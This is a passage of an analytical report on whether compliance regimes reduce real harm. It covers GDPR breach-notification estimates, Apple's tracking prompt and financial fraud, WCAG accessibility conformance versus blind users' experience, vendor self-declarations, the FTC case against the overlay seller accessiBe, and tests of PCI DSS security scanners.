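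CNIL then added the sales that companies lose when victims become wary of shopping online. In data from a German card provider, victims of card theft made 1.02 online purchases a week afterwards, down from 1.32, which cost businesses about €2.06 per victim per week. The researchers followed the victims for only 18 weeks, and the victims' habits had not recovered by then. CNIL assumed that the loss would shrink by 0.5% or 1% a week, which gave a total of €206 to €412 in lost sales per theft. It applied similar proportions to other kinds of identity theft.

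This raised the estimated savings to between €585 million and €1.4 billion. Nearly a third of the savings depends on the assumed rate of recovery, for which CNIL found no research. CNIL attributes 82% of the benefit to companies, because they refund most victims and bear all the lost sales.

The larger weakness is that the two percentages describe American state laws. CNIL did not measure whether identity theft in Europe fell after the GDPR, so its figure shows what the law would be worth if it worked as well as those laws did. Kesari's results give some reason to think it might, because they favour laws that, like the GDPR, require companies to notify a regulator of breaches but not to notify people of low-risk ones.

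The figure might also be too low, since it leaves out ransomware and the effect of the security duties. CNIL describes it as preliminary. It estimates the value of telling people about breaches and doesn't cover the value of asking them for consent.

### Fraud after Apple restricted tracking

The best evidence that less tracking leads to less fraud comes from Apple's App Tracking Transparency. Since 26 April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before using the phone's advertising identifier, a number that lets companies combine data about the same person from different apps. By March 2022, 17% of iPhone users had agreed.

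Advertising data can give criminals the recent details they need for fraud, such as a current address or location, and identifiers that let them link scattered facts to one person. Some fraudsters have bought such data openly. In one American case, a company obtained the bank details of payday loan applicants, then took money from their accounts without permission. In another, a data broker sold lists of financially vulnerable people to gangs that ran sweepstake and psychic scams.

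Apple's rule did not affect Android phones, so Bian, Pagel and colleagues, in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023, revised August 2025), tested whether complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency for financial products, fell more where more people had iPhones. They estimated the share of iPhones in each US ZIP code from the phones that visited local shops and banks, then compared ZIP codes in the same county and month.

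The complaints fell by 6.1% for each increase of about 10 percentage points in the iPhone share. Before Apple's change, complaint trends had not differed significantly between districts with many iPhones and those with few. The gap appeared within two months and widened over time. Such an early effect is plausible because 44% of identity theft victims in a 2021 survey had discovered the crime within a day.

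The effect varied with the kind of complaint, as this table shows:

| Complaints | Change for about 10 points more iPhones |
|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: all | −6.1% |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: credit reports | −5.5% |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: debt collection | −5.7% |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: student loans and mortgages | No significant change |
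| Federal Trade Commission: identity theft | −2.5% |
| Federal Trade Commission: all fraud and consumer complaints | −1.1% |
| Federal Trade Commission: losses over $1,000 | −1.8% |

This pattern suggests that the data mattered. A thief can use stolen details to open a credit card in someone's name, and the card then shows up on that person's credit report, but stolen details are less likely to lead to a dispute over a student loan. Bian and colleagues searched the text of identity theft reports and found that those containing words linked to fraud or the misuse of data fell by 7.2%, with no change in the rest.

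The researchers also looked for evidence further up the supply chain. After Apple's change, companies with iPhone apps suffered fewer cyber incidents than companies without them. On criminal forums, posts about Apple devices fell by over 30% compared with posts about drugs, weapons and human trafficking. Prices for stolen financial data rose, possibly because less of it was on sale. The researchers call this evidence indicative because they can't observe much of the trade.

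They also estimate that Apple's rule saves Americans about $274 million a year. They start with the $6 billion in fraud losses that people reported in 2021. They then apply a 1.1% fall in complaints with a financial loss for every 10 percentage points of iPhone share, which comes to 5.5% because about half of Americans' smartphones are iPhones. Finally, they multiply the resulting $330 million by 83%, the share of users who refused tracking.

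That last step seems to be a mistake. The 1.1% already accounts for the iPhone users who agreed to tracking, so applying the 83% discounts for them twice. Without it, the saving would be about $330 million. More importantly, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.1% includes zero, so the dollar figure is much weaker evidence than the fall in complaints about credit and identity theft.

### The reverse experiment

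If restricting data reduces fraud, removing a restriction should increase it. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, adopted rules that would have required internet providers to get consent before using or sharing customers' browsing history. Congress repealed them in March 2017, before they fully took effect.

Bian and colleagues looked at which providers served each district and how much data those providers' apps collected. Complaints rose after the repeal in areas served by the providers whose apps collected the most data. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to this data collection was associated with 3.9% more complaints in comparisons within the same county. This test does not depend on who owns an iPhone, so a flaw in the Apple comparison would be unlikely to produce the same result.

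However, the researchers measured how much data providers collect using the privacy labels in Apple's app store, which Apple did not introduce until the end of 2020. The test therefore assumes that the providers collecting the most data then were also collecting the most in 2017. And because the rules had never fully applied, the repeal changed providers' expectations more than what they were allowed to do.

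### What complaints can and cannot show

Complaints are an imperfect measure of fraud because many victims never report it. Earlier research also found that residents of mostly Black and Hispanic areas complained less often for the same amount of victimisation. When Bian and colleagues corrected for this, the estimated fall grew slightly, from 6.1% to 6.9%. If Apple's prompt also made people more alert to the misuse of their data, iPhone users should have complained more, not less.

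About half of the complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concern the three big credit bureaus, often over credit report errors, only some of which result from fraud. Leaving out the credit bureaus did not change the result much.

A more serious concern is that iPhone owners tend to be richer and better educated, and the study period includes the pandemic. Fraud involving relief payments may have hit poorer areas harder, which would make areas with many iPhones look safer. The researchers found no similar gap after the relief payments of April and December 2020, which counts against this explanation. But the estimated effect shrank by up to half when they allowed for differences in age, income, education and unemployment.

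The 6.1% figure also seems doubtful. If it held across the whole range of iPhone ownership, complaints nationwide would have been about a third higher without Apple's prompt, which is a large effect for one change in phone software. Some criminals may have switched from targeting iPhone users to targeting Android users, which would widen the gap between districts without preventing as much fraud overall. Bian and colleagues found evidence against such a shift within districts but could not fully rule it out. It seems likely that the prompt reduced fraud, but less likely that it did so by as much as the main estimate suggests.

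### Apple's prompt compared with a cookie banner

Apple's prompt is also a request for consent, and the default is no tracking until the user agrees, as EU law requires for cookies. If an iPhone user refuses, the operating system withholds the identifier, and the app's developer cannot override the choice. On a website, honoring a refusal depends on the owner's own scripts, and most of the sites that Bouhoula and colleagues tested set tracking cookies even after a visitor had clicked "reject".

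Apple also requires every app to use the same form of prompt, whereas website owners design their own banners. Apps may not show the prompt again to someone who has declined. Because Apple introduced all its restrictions together, the fraud study can't show how much of the effect came from the default, the standard design or the technical enforcement.

None of these studies shows that cookie banners reduced fraud, identity theft or any other harm. Even if website tracking contributes to fraud, any benefit from the banners is probably small. Apple cut off the identifier for 83% of iPhone users, but the GDPR as a whole, including the banners, had no clear effect on the number of advertising trackers.

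## Whether websites that meet the accessibility standard work for disabled people

Accessibility researchers can test directly whether websites that pass the checklist work for disabled people. For example, they can ask a blind person to book a concert ticket and see whether the person succeeds, whereas privacy researchers usually have to infer harm from complaints and crime reports.

The checklist is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an industry body, wrote the first version in 1999 and replaced it with WCAG 2.0 in 2008. The guidelines themselves are voluntary, but many countries' laws refer to them.

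### How WCAG is built

WCAG 2.0 has four principles. People must be able to perceive a page's content, operate its controls and understand both, and the page must be robust enough to work with different browsers and assistive tools, such as screen readers, which read pages aloud. The principles are divided into 12 guidelines, which contain 61 testable success criteria.

Each criterion belongs to level A, AA or AAA. A page conforms at level A if it meets every A criterion, at AA if it also meets every AA criterion, and at AAA if it meets them all. Most legal obligations require AA.

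Criterion 1.1.1, for example, is a level A criterion under the first principle. It requires images to have a text alternative that a screen reader can read out. W3C also publishes techniques that it considers sufficient to meet each criterion, such as putting the text in a particular place in the page's code.

Ordinary checking software can detect that an image has no text description, but not whether a description is useful. A photograph of a bus timetable with the description "image" would pass. Language models can write fuller descriptions, but *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of research, lists invented image descriptions among the new problems they cause. Software is better suited to criteria it can measure, such as level AA's requirement that ordinary text have a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background.

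The Disability Rights Commission's *The Web* (2004), an investigation by a British public body, included an expert inspection of 20 websites. If nobody had followed up the warnings from the testing software, 69% of the problems covered by WCAG 1.0 would have gone undetected. But 95% of the warnings that the experts checked were false alarms.

### What 32 blind users ran into

*Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (2012), by Christopher Power, Freire and colleagues, is the most detailed study of the coverage gap. They asked 32 blind people to use screen readers for everyday tasks, such as finding information about council tax, on 16 websites. Ten people tried each site, thinking aloud and rating the severity of every problem they met. The researchers then looked for a WCAG criterion that directly addressed each problem and checked whether the page met it.

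The users encountered 1,383 problems, and WCAG 2.0 covered 50.4% of them. Most of the covered problems occurred on pages that violated the relevant criterion, but 8.4% of all problems occurred on pages that met the relevant criterion. Even if every site had met every criterion and every repair had worked, about 58% of the problems would have remained.

Users complained 117 times that they could not tell where a link led, and in 41 of those cases the page had correctly applied the criterion on link purpose. Some users also wanted a spoken description that plays with a video, but a site can meet level A by providing a written description of what happens on screen.

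The largest groups of problems that the standard did not cover concerned where websites put information. In 88 cases users followed a sensible link and did not find the information they expected, and in 99 they found information where they had not expected it. On a museum's website, for example, the page about an object did not list the room it was in.

The 50.4% figure does not measure how much good WCAG does, because the 1,383 problems exclude any barrier that a website had already removed by following WCAG. Removing those barriers raises the share of remaining problems that WCAG does not cover, and the researchers had looked for sites that claimed to conform. On more typical websites, WCAG would probably have covered more than half of the problems.

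### Did conforming sites cause fewer problems?

The study's results for individual sites show how loosely conformance and experience can be related:

| Website | WCAG 2.0 level | Criteria violated | Problems | Major or catastrophic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lflegal.com | AAA | 0 | 51 | 18 |
| Department of Health | A | 6 | 94 | 44 |
| Pret (sandwich chain) | Fails | 21 | 54 | 17 |
| British Museum | Fails | 8 | 156 | 67 |
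| Ticketmaster | Fails | 35 | 198 | 90 |

Users had 51 problems on the only site at level AAA and 54 on Pret's, which violated 21 criteria. Severe problems were about equally common on the two sites. But the tasks differed from site to site, and finding something on a small website may be easy even if the code is poor, so comparing one pair of sites provides little evidence about WCAG.

Conformance looks more useful across all 16 sites. The 12 that met WCAG 1.0 at level A or AA averaged 65 problems, compared with 151 for the four that failed, a statistically significant difference. After the researchers excluded Ticketmaster as an outlier, the number of different WCAG 2.0 criteria a site violated also correlated with the number of problems per user (r = 0.54), accounting for about 29% of the variation between sites. The total number of violations made no detectable difference.

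For WCAG 2.0, however, Power and colleagues found no significant difference, and they concluded that meeting level A does not mean that users will have fewer problems. The sample was too small to support much of a conclusion. Despite a wide search, it included only four conforming sites, two at level A and one at each of the higher levels. Those four averaged 63 problems and the other 12 averaged 94, but with so few sites, even a reduction of a third could easily be due to chance.

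The researchers tried to enlarge the conforming group by adding three sites that had missed level A by a single violation: Digizen, JISC and Royal Mail. But their published statistical test results do not match that grouping. Recalculated from the paper's table, the seven sites in the enlarged group average 59 problems and the other nine average 108, a significant difference (p = 0.03). The published result appears if the sites of York's council and a Scottish health agency replace two of the three added sites, which suggests a mix-up. The same method reproduces the paper's WCAG 1.0 result exactly.

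So the paper's data are more favourable to WCAG 2.0 than its conclusion is, but they do not show that conformance caused the difference. The four sites that failed WCAG 1.0 belonged to the British Museum, NHS Direct, Ford and Ticketmaster, and large sites like these may be harder for anyone to use. Organisations that conform may also design better websites in general.

### Accessibility or usability?

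Some practitioners objected that many of the problems the standard did not cover were not about accessibility. In an email discussion of the paper, Léonie Watson pointed out that a slow page or a broken link hinders sighted people just as much. In the same discussion, Gunnarsson (2012) called the work "a good usability study, but not a good accessibility one" and thought it put too much responsibility on web designers, since better screen readers and better training in using them might have prevented some of the problems.

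This objection explains only part of the gap. WCAG had no criterion for six kinds of problem: the two about misplaced content, slow pages, broken links, overcomplicated site structures and documents available in only one format. These account for 256 of the 1,383 problems. If we exclude them all as general usability faults, WCAG 2.0 still covers only 62% of the rest.

Power and colleagues replied that accessibility means being able to use the web, whatever the obstacle. They cited earlier research in which blind people rated the problems they shared with sighted people as more severe. They also noted that WCAG already covers some usability issues, such as helping people correct errors in a form.

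The distinction matters less for measuring harm than for a law against discrimination, which is about disabled people being worse off than others. A blind person who can't find the checkout still can't buy a ticket, although that failure can't be blamed entirely on a rule aimed only at disability barriers.

### Other estimates of the coverage gap

The Disability Rights Commission had found a similar gap eight years earlier with a wider range of people. Its panel of 50, which included people with impaired sight, hearing or movement and people with dyslexia, attempted 913 tasks on 100 websites. Blind people succeeded in 53% of their tasks, while the other groups averaged 82%. Of the 585 problems identified, 45% did not violate any of the checkpoints listed in WCAG 1.0.

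W3C (2004) publicly disputed this, saying that its guidelines covered 95% of the barriers. That figure refers only to the most frequent problems, and 18 of the 95 percentage points fall under separate guidelines for browsers and media players. Website owners can't choose their visitors' browsers, so the remaining 77% is the better figure for judging WCAG.

The lowest estimates came from a much smaller study, *Validating WCAG versions 1.0 and 2.0 through usability testing with disabled users* (Rømen and Svanæs, 2012), which tested two websites with seven disabled people and a control group of six.

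| Study | Disabled participants | Covered by WCAG 1.0 | Covered by WCAG 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability Rights Commission | 50 | 55% | Not tested |
| W3C's reading of the same data | 50 | 77% of the most frequent problems | Not tested |
| Power and colleagues | 32 | 43% | 50% |
| Rømen and Svanæs | 7 | 27% | About 32% |

The differences partly reflect judgement. Power and colleagues counted a problem as covered only if a criterion was clearly relevant. But even after allowing for their small sample, Rømen and Svanæs estimated that WCAG 2.0 covered no more than 49% of problems. W3C's new version seems to have done little to cover the problems that the old one missed.

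The Disability Rights Commission's investigation also included a small comparison that favours accessible design. Blind people completed nearly all their tasks on three websites with high accessibility ratings, but only 67% on three with low ratings. Sighted people completed all or nearly all of their tasks on both sets of sites. Blind people took an average of 114 seconds per task on the highly rated sites, compared with 173 on the others, though sighted people needed only 36 on the highly rated sites. The Commission observed that sighted people were also faster on the accessible sites.

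### One website in several versions

Two experiments avoided selection effects by building several versions of one website and assigning people to them at random.

Schmutz, Sonderegger and Sauer, in *Implementing Recommendations From Web Accessibility Guidelines* (2017), tested three versions of a Liechtenstein municipality's website. The versions had the same text and pictures but differed on 13 criteria, so that one met level AA, one met level A and one failed. On the failing version, for instance, the links for emailing officials were all labelled "link". The participants were 55 people with impaired sight, most of them blind, and 55 people without impairments.

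The visually impaired participants completed 58% of their tasks on the failing version, 60% at level A and 75% at level AA. Their average time per task fell from 260 seconds on the failing version to 199 at level AA. People without impairments also did somewhat better at level AA, and across both groups the improvement over the failing version was significant. Level A was not significantly better than the failing version, so a site that meets only level A may gain little.

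A later experiment did not confirm the benefit. *How compliance with web accessibility standards shapes the experiences of users* (Vollenwyder, Petralito and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of an online vegetable shop, built to differ on 21 accessibility criteria. The differences had no significant effect on task completion, speed or satisfaction, either for 66 people with impaired sight or for 65 without.

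The shop experiment was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Visually impaired shoppers completed 74% of their tasks on the AA version and 67% on the other. A rough calculation from the published averages gives this difference a margin of error from about 10 points worse to 24 points better, which includes the 17-point gain in the earlier experiment.

The setting may also have affected the results. Vollenwyder's *Why Web Professionals Design for Accessibility* (2022), a thesis that includes the experiment, suggests that the participants were unusually skilled, because they had to complete the whole study online without help. They also knew how online shops work, and someone who expects a checkout button will probably find it even if its label is poor.

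The participants' comments favoured the AA version. Visually impaired people made an average of 1.9 positive and 0.9 negative remarks each about it, compared with 1.2 positive and 1.7 negative about the other version. Completion rates may therefore understate the harm, since a skilled user can complete a task on a bad website and still find it tiresome.

### Newer versions of WCAG

All this evidence concerns WCAG 1.0 and 2.0. In 2018, version 2.1 added 17 criteria, which *Advancing Web Accessibility* (2023) describes as aimed at mobile users and people with low vision or cognitive and learning disabilities. *The Accessibility Capability Boundary* (2026) gives 2.2 as the current version, with the same four principles. The additions may have made compliant websites work better for those groups, but they do not address the misplaced content that troubled blind users in 2012.

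Recent work suggests that barriers remain common. The American Foundation for the Blind (2024) asked 20 blind and low-vision people to keep diaries for ten days, and they recorded an average of 17.7 barriers each. The diaries do not show how many of those barriers were on websites that met the standard.

Modern websites also change while people use them, which creates faults that are easy to miss when inspecting a page. *A11yLTLNav* (2026), on a tool for detecting such faults, gives the example of a correctly labelled dialog box that opens without receiving keyboard focus, so a blind user may not be able to reach it. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) acknowledges that some websites are hard to check for conformance page by page and discusses why.

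### When evaluators disagree

Comparing websites that meet the standard with websites that fail it depends on evaluators being able to tell them apart. W3C aimed for at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators to agree on whether a page meets a criterion. Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2012) tested this in *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* by asking 25 experienced evaluators to audit the same four pages independently.

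The evaluators averaged 70–75% agreement and almost never reached 80%. About 29% of their judgements were wrong. Trained novices agreed with one another about as often but were less accurate. Combining the findings of two experienced evaluators worked best, but this caught at most 76% of the true problems, and 24% of the results were false alarms. Harper suggested that evaluators might agree more if they discussed their findings, but knew of no research that had tested this.

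Such errors make WCAG look less effective than it is. If researchers label some failing sites as conforming and some conforming sites as failing, the two groups become more alike and the measured difference in users' problems shrinks. Website owners may also pass one audit and fail another without changing anything. A claim of conformance can therefore be false even when the owner and the evaluator are honest.

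## How often accessibility is delivered and how often it is only claimed

WCAG can help disabled people only on websites that meet it, and most don't. Every year since 2019, WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, has run testing software on the home pages of a million popular websites. WebAIM (2025) detected WCAG failures on 94.8% of them, down from 97.8% in 2019. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) gives the latest figure as 95.9%, about two points lower than in 2019 after seven years of laws, lawsuits and training.

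### What a scan of a million pages can show

The software loads each page as a browser would, then looks for faults that almost certainly break a level A or AA criterion. In 2025 six kinds of fault, all of which take little work to fix, made up 96% of the errors it found. Text with too little contrast appeared on 79.1% of pages, images without a text alternative on 55.5%, and unlabelled form fields on 48.2%. The other three were empty links, empty buttons and pages that don't declare their language.

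WebAIM (2024) reported that the number of errors per page had risen 13.6% in one year. The number fell back in the next report, then regained most of that increase in the one after.

| Report | Pages with detected failures | Average errors per page |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 96.3% | 50 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 |

WebAIM concludes from the latest results that the web is less accessible than it was a year ago. The share of failing pages rose by 1.1 points, which Ott thinks a statistician would call normal variation. The rise is too large to be sampling error, because with a million pages chance alone would move the share by less than a tenth of a point. But the list of popular sites changes every year, and some of the rise may come from sites new to the list.

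The true share of failing pages must be higher than 95.9%, because software cannot fully judge most criteria. HTTP Archive, which runs a similar survey with different software, cites a comparison by British government developers in which every popular tool found fewer than half of the errors.

The headline figure also misses some progress, because a single low-contrast caption is enough to fail a page. In 2025, 23.4% of pages had five errors or fewer. WebAIM found that pages with few errors had been improving while pages with many had been getting worse. The scan covers only home pages and doesn't attempt any tasks, so it doesn't show whether a blind visitor could complete a purchase.

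Home pages on American government (.gov) websites averaged 19.6 errors in 2025, compared with 51 overall and 71.2 for shopping sites. The law may explain some of the difference, since government bodies in the United States have had accessibility duties for decades. But government pages also seldom carry adverts, and pages with adverts from most of the big networks had more errors than average.

WebAIM also found that sites using OneTrust, which supplies cookie banners, averaged only 36.8 errors. A cookie banner doesn't add text alternatives to images, so the low average probably comes from the kind of company that buys one. The same selection effect could explain part of the .gov result.

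Some sites add accessibility features that don't work. ARIA is a set of code labels that screen readers use to identify what each part of a page does. Pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 on pages without it, partly because complex pages use it more. But 35% of the menus that developers had marked up with ARIA created barriers because they lacked code they needed. One in ten "skip" links, which let keyboard users jump past the navigation, was broken.

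### What suppliers claim in a conformance report

The scan measures conformance whether or not a website claims it. To find out how many claims are false, researchers need written claims they can compare with the products. American software suppliers make many such claims on a form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, or VPAT.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, designed the form, which lists the items of an accessibility standard. The supplier states whether the product meets each item fully, partly or not at all, or whether the item does not apply, and adds an explanation. The completed form is called an accessibility conformance report. It is a self-declaration, and nobody has to check it before the supplier hands it over.

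Buyers such as universities and government agencies ask for the report when choosing between products. They can use the answers to rule out a product, demand a date for repairs, or write the supplier's promises into the contract. These uses all depend on the answers being accurate.

DeLancey (2015), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation*, tested 17 of these forms from companies that supplied databases and journals to Western Kentucky University's library. Each form had 16 items based on the US federal standard of the time. DeLancey ran a scanner on each product's main page, a page of search results and an article. The scanner could check 189 of the 272 entries. In 37 of those (19.6%), the supplier had claimed full compliance or marked the item as not applicable, but the scanner found a fault. DeLancey confirmed each fault by hand.

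Only one of the suppliers' 17 forms matched the scan on every point. Nine suppliers claimed that all their images had text alternatives, but the scanner found images without them on 14 of the 17 products, so at least six of the nine were wrong. Three-quarters of the suppliers said their text-entry forms were fully compliant, but every product had at least a minor fault in these forms.

The 19.6% probably understates how often a favourable answer was wrong, because the 189 entries include some in which the supplier admitted a fault, and these could not be false claims of compliance. Suppliers claimed full compliance on 64% of the items they considered applicable. If the checked entries followed that pattern, between 20% and 31% of the favourable answers were wrong. Scanning more pages, or checking the other 83 entries manually, would probably have found more wrong answers. However, one minor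 fault was enough to make an entry wrong, and the sample came from a single library.

Many of the errors seem to come from ignorance. One supplier claimed to offer a way past repeated navigation links because its "pages can be bookmarked", which has nothing to do with the requirement. Another wrote only that its forms "should" work with assistive technology. Customer service staff often did not know where to find a VPAT. Nine suppliers sent theirs within a week, but one took nine months, and another had sent nothing after ten months.

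The form also had no item that clearly addressed PDFs, and 12 of the 17 suppliers did not mention them. Most of the suppliers delivered articles as PDFs, which a screen reader cannot read if they are only scanned images. A supplier could therefore have answered every question truthfully even if a blind student could not read the articles in its database.

In 2005, researchers found that 30% of websites claiming to conform to WCAG overstated their conformance. In 2025, US federal agencies reported that suppliers' conformance reports were still inconsistent or unreliable, so the agencies had to check conformance themselves.

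### How the US government checks what it buys

Federal agencies have a legal duty to check that their technology is accessible. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress amended in 1998, requires them to buy, build and use technology that disabled people can use. For websites, the standard is now WCAG level AA.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's purchasing, must assess agencies' compliance every year. For its *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, 60 agencies answered questions about their own work, and GSA turned the answers into scores from 0 to 5.

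| Area | Average score | GSA's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility in agency policies | 3.04 | High |
| Accessibility in procurement | 3.44 | High |
| Testing and repair | 2.00 | Low |
| Conformance of the technology itself | 1.96 | Low |

The scores drop when the work moves from documents to products, and the same happens within procurement. When inviting bids, 48% of agencies almost always (at least 90% of the time) include the accessibility requirements. Only 38% almost always put a compliance clause in the contract. Only 30% almost always verify that the delivered product conforms, and 27% rarely or never do. (GSA's summary gives "less than 30%" for those that almost always verify, but its detailed figures are 30% for agencies and 29% for the bodies within them.)

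GSA found no meaningful correlation between procurement scores and how accessible the technology was. It concludes that buying rules don't ensure accessible products unless somebody tests them. Testing and repair scores did correlate moderately with conformance.

GSA also combined policy, procurement and testing into a single implementation score. Of the 36 agencies that scored above 2.5 for implementation, 16 (44%) also scored above 2.5 for conformance. Of the other 24, three (13%) did. GSA concludes that implementation, rather than agency size, drives conformance.

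That conclusion is stronger than the data support. GSA gave some agencies a conformance score of zero because they said they lacked the resources to test anything. Testing also counts towards the implementation score, so an agency that tests nothing does badly on both, and the two scores would be related even if testing had never improved a page. There is also a bias in the other direction, because agencies that test more of their technology find more faults and so tend to report lower conformance.

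Reported conformance depends heavily on which pages are tested. Agencies tested 37% of their public web pages in the past year and reported that 72% of those fully conformed. GSA also asked for results on each agency's ten most viewed public pages, and only 37% of those pages fully conformed. GSA doesn't explain the gap. Popular pages may be more complex, or agencies may mostly test pages that pass easily. The lower figure is the better guide to what the public encounters, because agencies could not choose which pages it covered.

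Only 12% to 17% of agencies, depending on the kind of technology, ask disabled people to try a product before releasing it. The other agencies could get a perfect conformance score and still not know whether people could use their services, because blind users have met many problems on pages that satisfied the relevant WCAG criterion.

About 70% of agencies set no deadline for repairing accessibility faults. Of those that do, 80% to 90% say they usually meet it. GSA takes this as evidence that management, not technical difficulty, is the main obstacle. GSA may be right, but the agencies that set deadlines probably already had the staff to meet them.

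Agencies can also buy a product that fails the standard, for instance when no product on the market fully meets it and this one comes closest. Eight agencies reported 979 exceptions of this kind. Roughly half of all agencies don't track their exceptions, and about two-thirds don't write the required plans for giving disabled people the same information or service in another way.

It isn't possible to tell whether the government is improving at accessibility, because GSA changed the criteria for fiscal 2025 and fewer bodies responded. The most viewed content conformed better than in earlier years, but GSA warns against comparing the results, partly because fewer agencies received zeros for reporting that they lacked the means to test.

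### Overlays and the case against accessiBe

Small businesses seldom have anyone who can repair a website, and several companies offer them a shortcut called an overlay, a script that the owner adds to the site. It changes how pages look and behave in the visitor's browser but does not change the site's own code.

One of the best-known overlay sellers is accessiBe, founded in Israel in 2018. It charged $490 a year to use its overlay, accessWidget, on a site with fewer than 1,000 pages. Its advertising claimed that adding one line of code would meet 30% of WCAG's requirements immediately, that AI would meet the other 70% within 48 hours, and that the software would then rescan the site daily to keep it compliant.

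The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused accessiBe of deceiving customers. Its complaint, *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*, describes manual tests of websites that used the company's overlay, including shops, banks, restaurants and medical sites. On some, keyboard users who entered the search box could not get out. On one, a mortgage calculator showed a down payment of 20%, but a screen reader would have read only the word "text".

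Some image descriptions on these sites would have passed an automated check without helping anyone. One website sold filet mignon, and the description of the picture was "gluten-free item".

The FTC's most damaging allegation is that accessiBe's own testers found errors on nearly all the websites they examined with the overlay installed. Meanwhile, accessiBe was paying for articles that looked like independent reviews. It paid one web design publication $1,900 for a review that promised compliance after 48 hours, and approved the text before publication.

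The FTC announced a settlement with accessiBe in January 2025 and made it final that April. The company had to pay $1 million and may no longer claim, without evidence, that its automated products can make any website compliant with WCAG or keep it compliant. The payment equals the standard price of about 2,000 yearly subscriptions to a product that the company had advertised as trusted by more than 167,000 businesses.

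AccessiBe admitted no wrongdoing, and no court examined the FTC's allegations. The company argues in *Making the internet more accessible for everyone* that the FTC relied on outdated information from 2019 to 2022 and possibly on flawed tests, and that outside experts could not reproduce many of the errors. The complaint gives examples from "a number of instances" but no failure rate, so it doesn't show how often the overlay failed or whether the sites would have been worse without it.

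But the company had promised that any website would comply, so even a few failures make that claim false. The company also points out that no customer has lost a court case because the overlay failed to make a site accessible. That may be what matters to a business that bought the overlay for fear of being sued, but it is not evidence that disabled people could use the business's website.

### Where the law stands

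Legal pressure on companies in Europe has grown since 28 June 2025, when EU countries began enforcing the European Accessibility Act, which covers online shops and many other consumer services. The Act applies to companies with customers in the EU, wherever they are headquartered (Wilson 2026, *EAA*). *The European Accessibility Act, 15 Months In* (Davis 2026) finds fewer large penalties than commentators had predicted and a few court cases with opposite outcomes.

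In June 2026 a court in Caen rejected the supermarket chain Carrefour's defence that its online shop already met 71% of France's accessibility checklist, according to TIC's en la Web's *El 71% de accesibilidad no te salva* (2026). The court held that the law requires a result, not just an effort, and gave Carrefour six months to make its website and app accessible. After that, Carrefour must pay €500 for each day of delay, or about €180,000 a year, which is probably less than a large retailer would spend on the repairs.

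A 2024 US federal rule requires state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. Those serving 50,000 people or more originally had until 24 April 2026. Four days before that deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved it to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special districts now have until 26 April 2028.

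The Department said it had overestimated the staff and technology available to these bodies. It also said the bodies would have faced lawsuits for missing the date. One disability organisation had objected to any delay, arguing that the rule had already gone through 14 years of consideration and public comment. An association representing schools had warned that the original dates could push districts into "rapid, procedural box-checking" instead of lasting improvements.

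More time may help some of them, but the federal record suggests it is not enough. Agencies have worked under Section 508 for more than two decades, and 35 of the 60 that GSA assessed still rate low or very low for conformance. Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, considers even the new timetable tight and urges governments to focus on what they buy. The requirements may also change before the deadline. *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026), from the National Association of Counties (NACo), reports that the Department plans to look for ways to make compliance cheaper.

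## Payment card security: merchants that passed and were still vulnerable

Software suppliers usually assess the accessibility of their own products, and many of their claims are wrong. The rules are stricter for merchants that accept payment cards, which must pay an outside company to test their security. The largest must also pass an on-site audit. Researchers have tested how well these checks detect security flaws.

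### How the card standard works

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets the rules for protecting card data. Visa led the development of the first version, which appeared in 2004. Since 2006, a council founded by Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB has maintained the standard. It has 12 main requirements, such as restricting who can see card data and testing security regularly. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) counted 851 separate controls in version 3.2.

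The standard is private, and the card companies enforce it through contracts. A merchant needs an account with a bank to receive card payments, and the bank asks for proof of compliance. An assessor told Stevens and colleagues that penalties for non-compliance are common, with fines of $5,000 to $100,000 a month. US federal law does not require compliance, but a few states, including Nevada, Minnesota and Washington, refer to the standard in their laws.

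According to Rahaman, Wang and Yao's *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), merchants of every size must fill in a questionnaire and have an outside company scan their systems over the internet every quarter. Merchants with more than 6 million card transactions a year, and some with between 1 and 6 million, must also have an on-site audit. Most online shops are much smaller, so no auditor visits them.

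The merchant chooses the scanning company and pays for the scan. The council's list of approved companies had 97 names in April 2019. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient scanner may attract customers who are tired of failing a strict one. But they think the problem is fixable, because a single council approves the companies and can remove those that do poor work.

The most detailed questionnaire for merchants has 340 questions, and a scanner can check the answers to only 31 of them. For the rest, the bank mostly relies on the merchant's honesty and competence. Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty for a false answer, although the card companies may fine the merchant if a breach later exposes the false answer.

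### A shop with 35 known flaws

To test the scanners, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with customer accounts, a shopping cart and a dummy payment system, using OpenCart, software that real merchants use. They added 35 security flaws that they could switch on or off. Six of the flaws concerned how the shop stored or displayed card numbers and passwords, which an outside scan can't check. The scanners were supposed to detect the other 29, and 26 of those were serious enough that a shop must fix them to pass.

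The researchers ordered scans from six companies as an ordinary customer would. Four of the companies were on the council's list. Each company first scanned the shop with every flaw switched on. The researchers then fixed only what the company told them to fix, had the shop scanned again, and counted the flaws that remained once it had passed.

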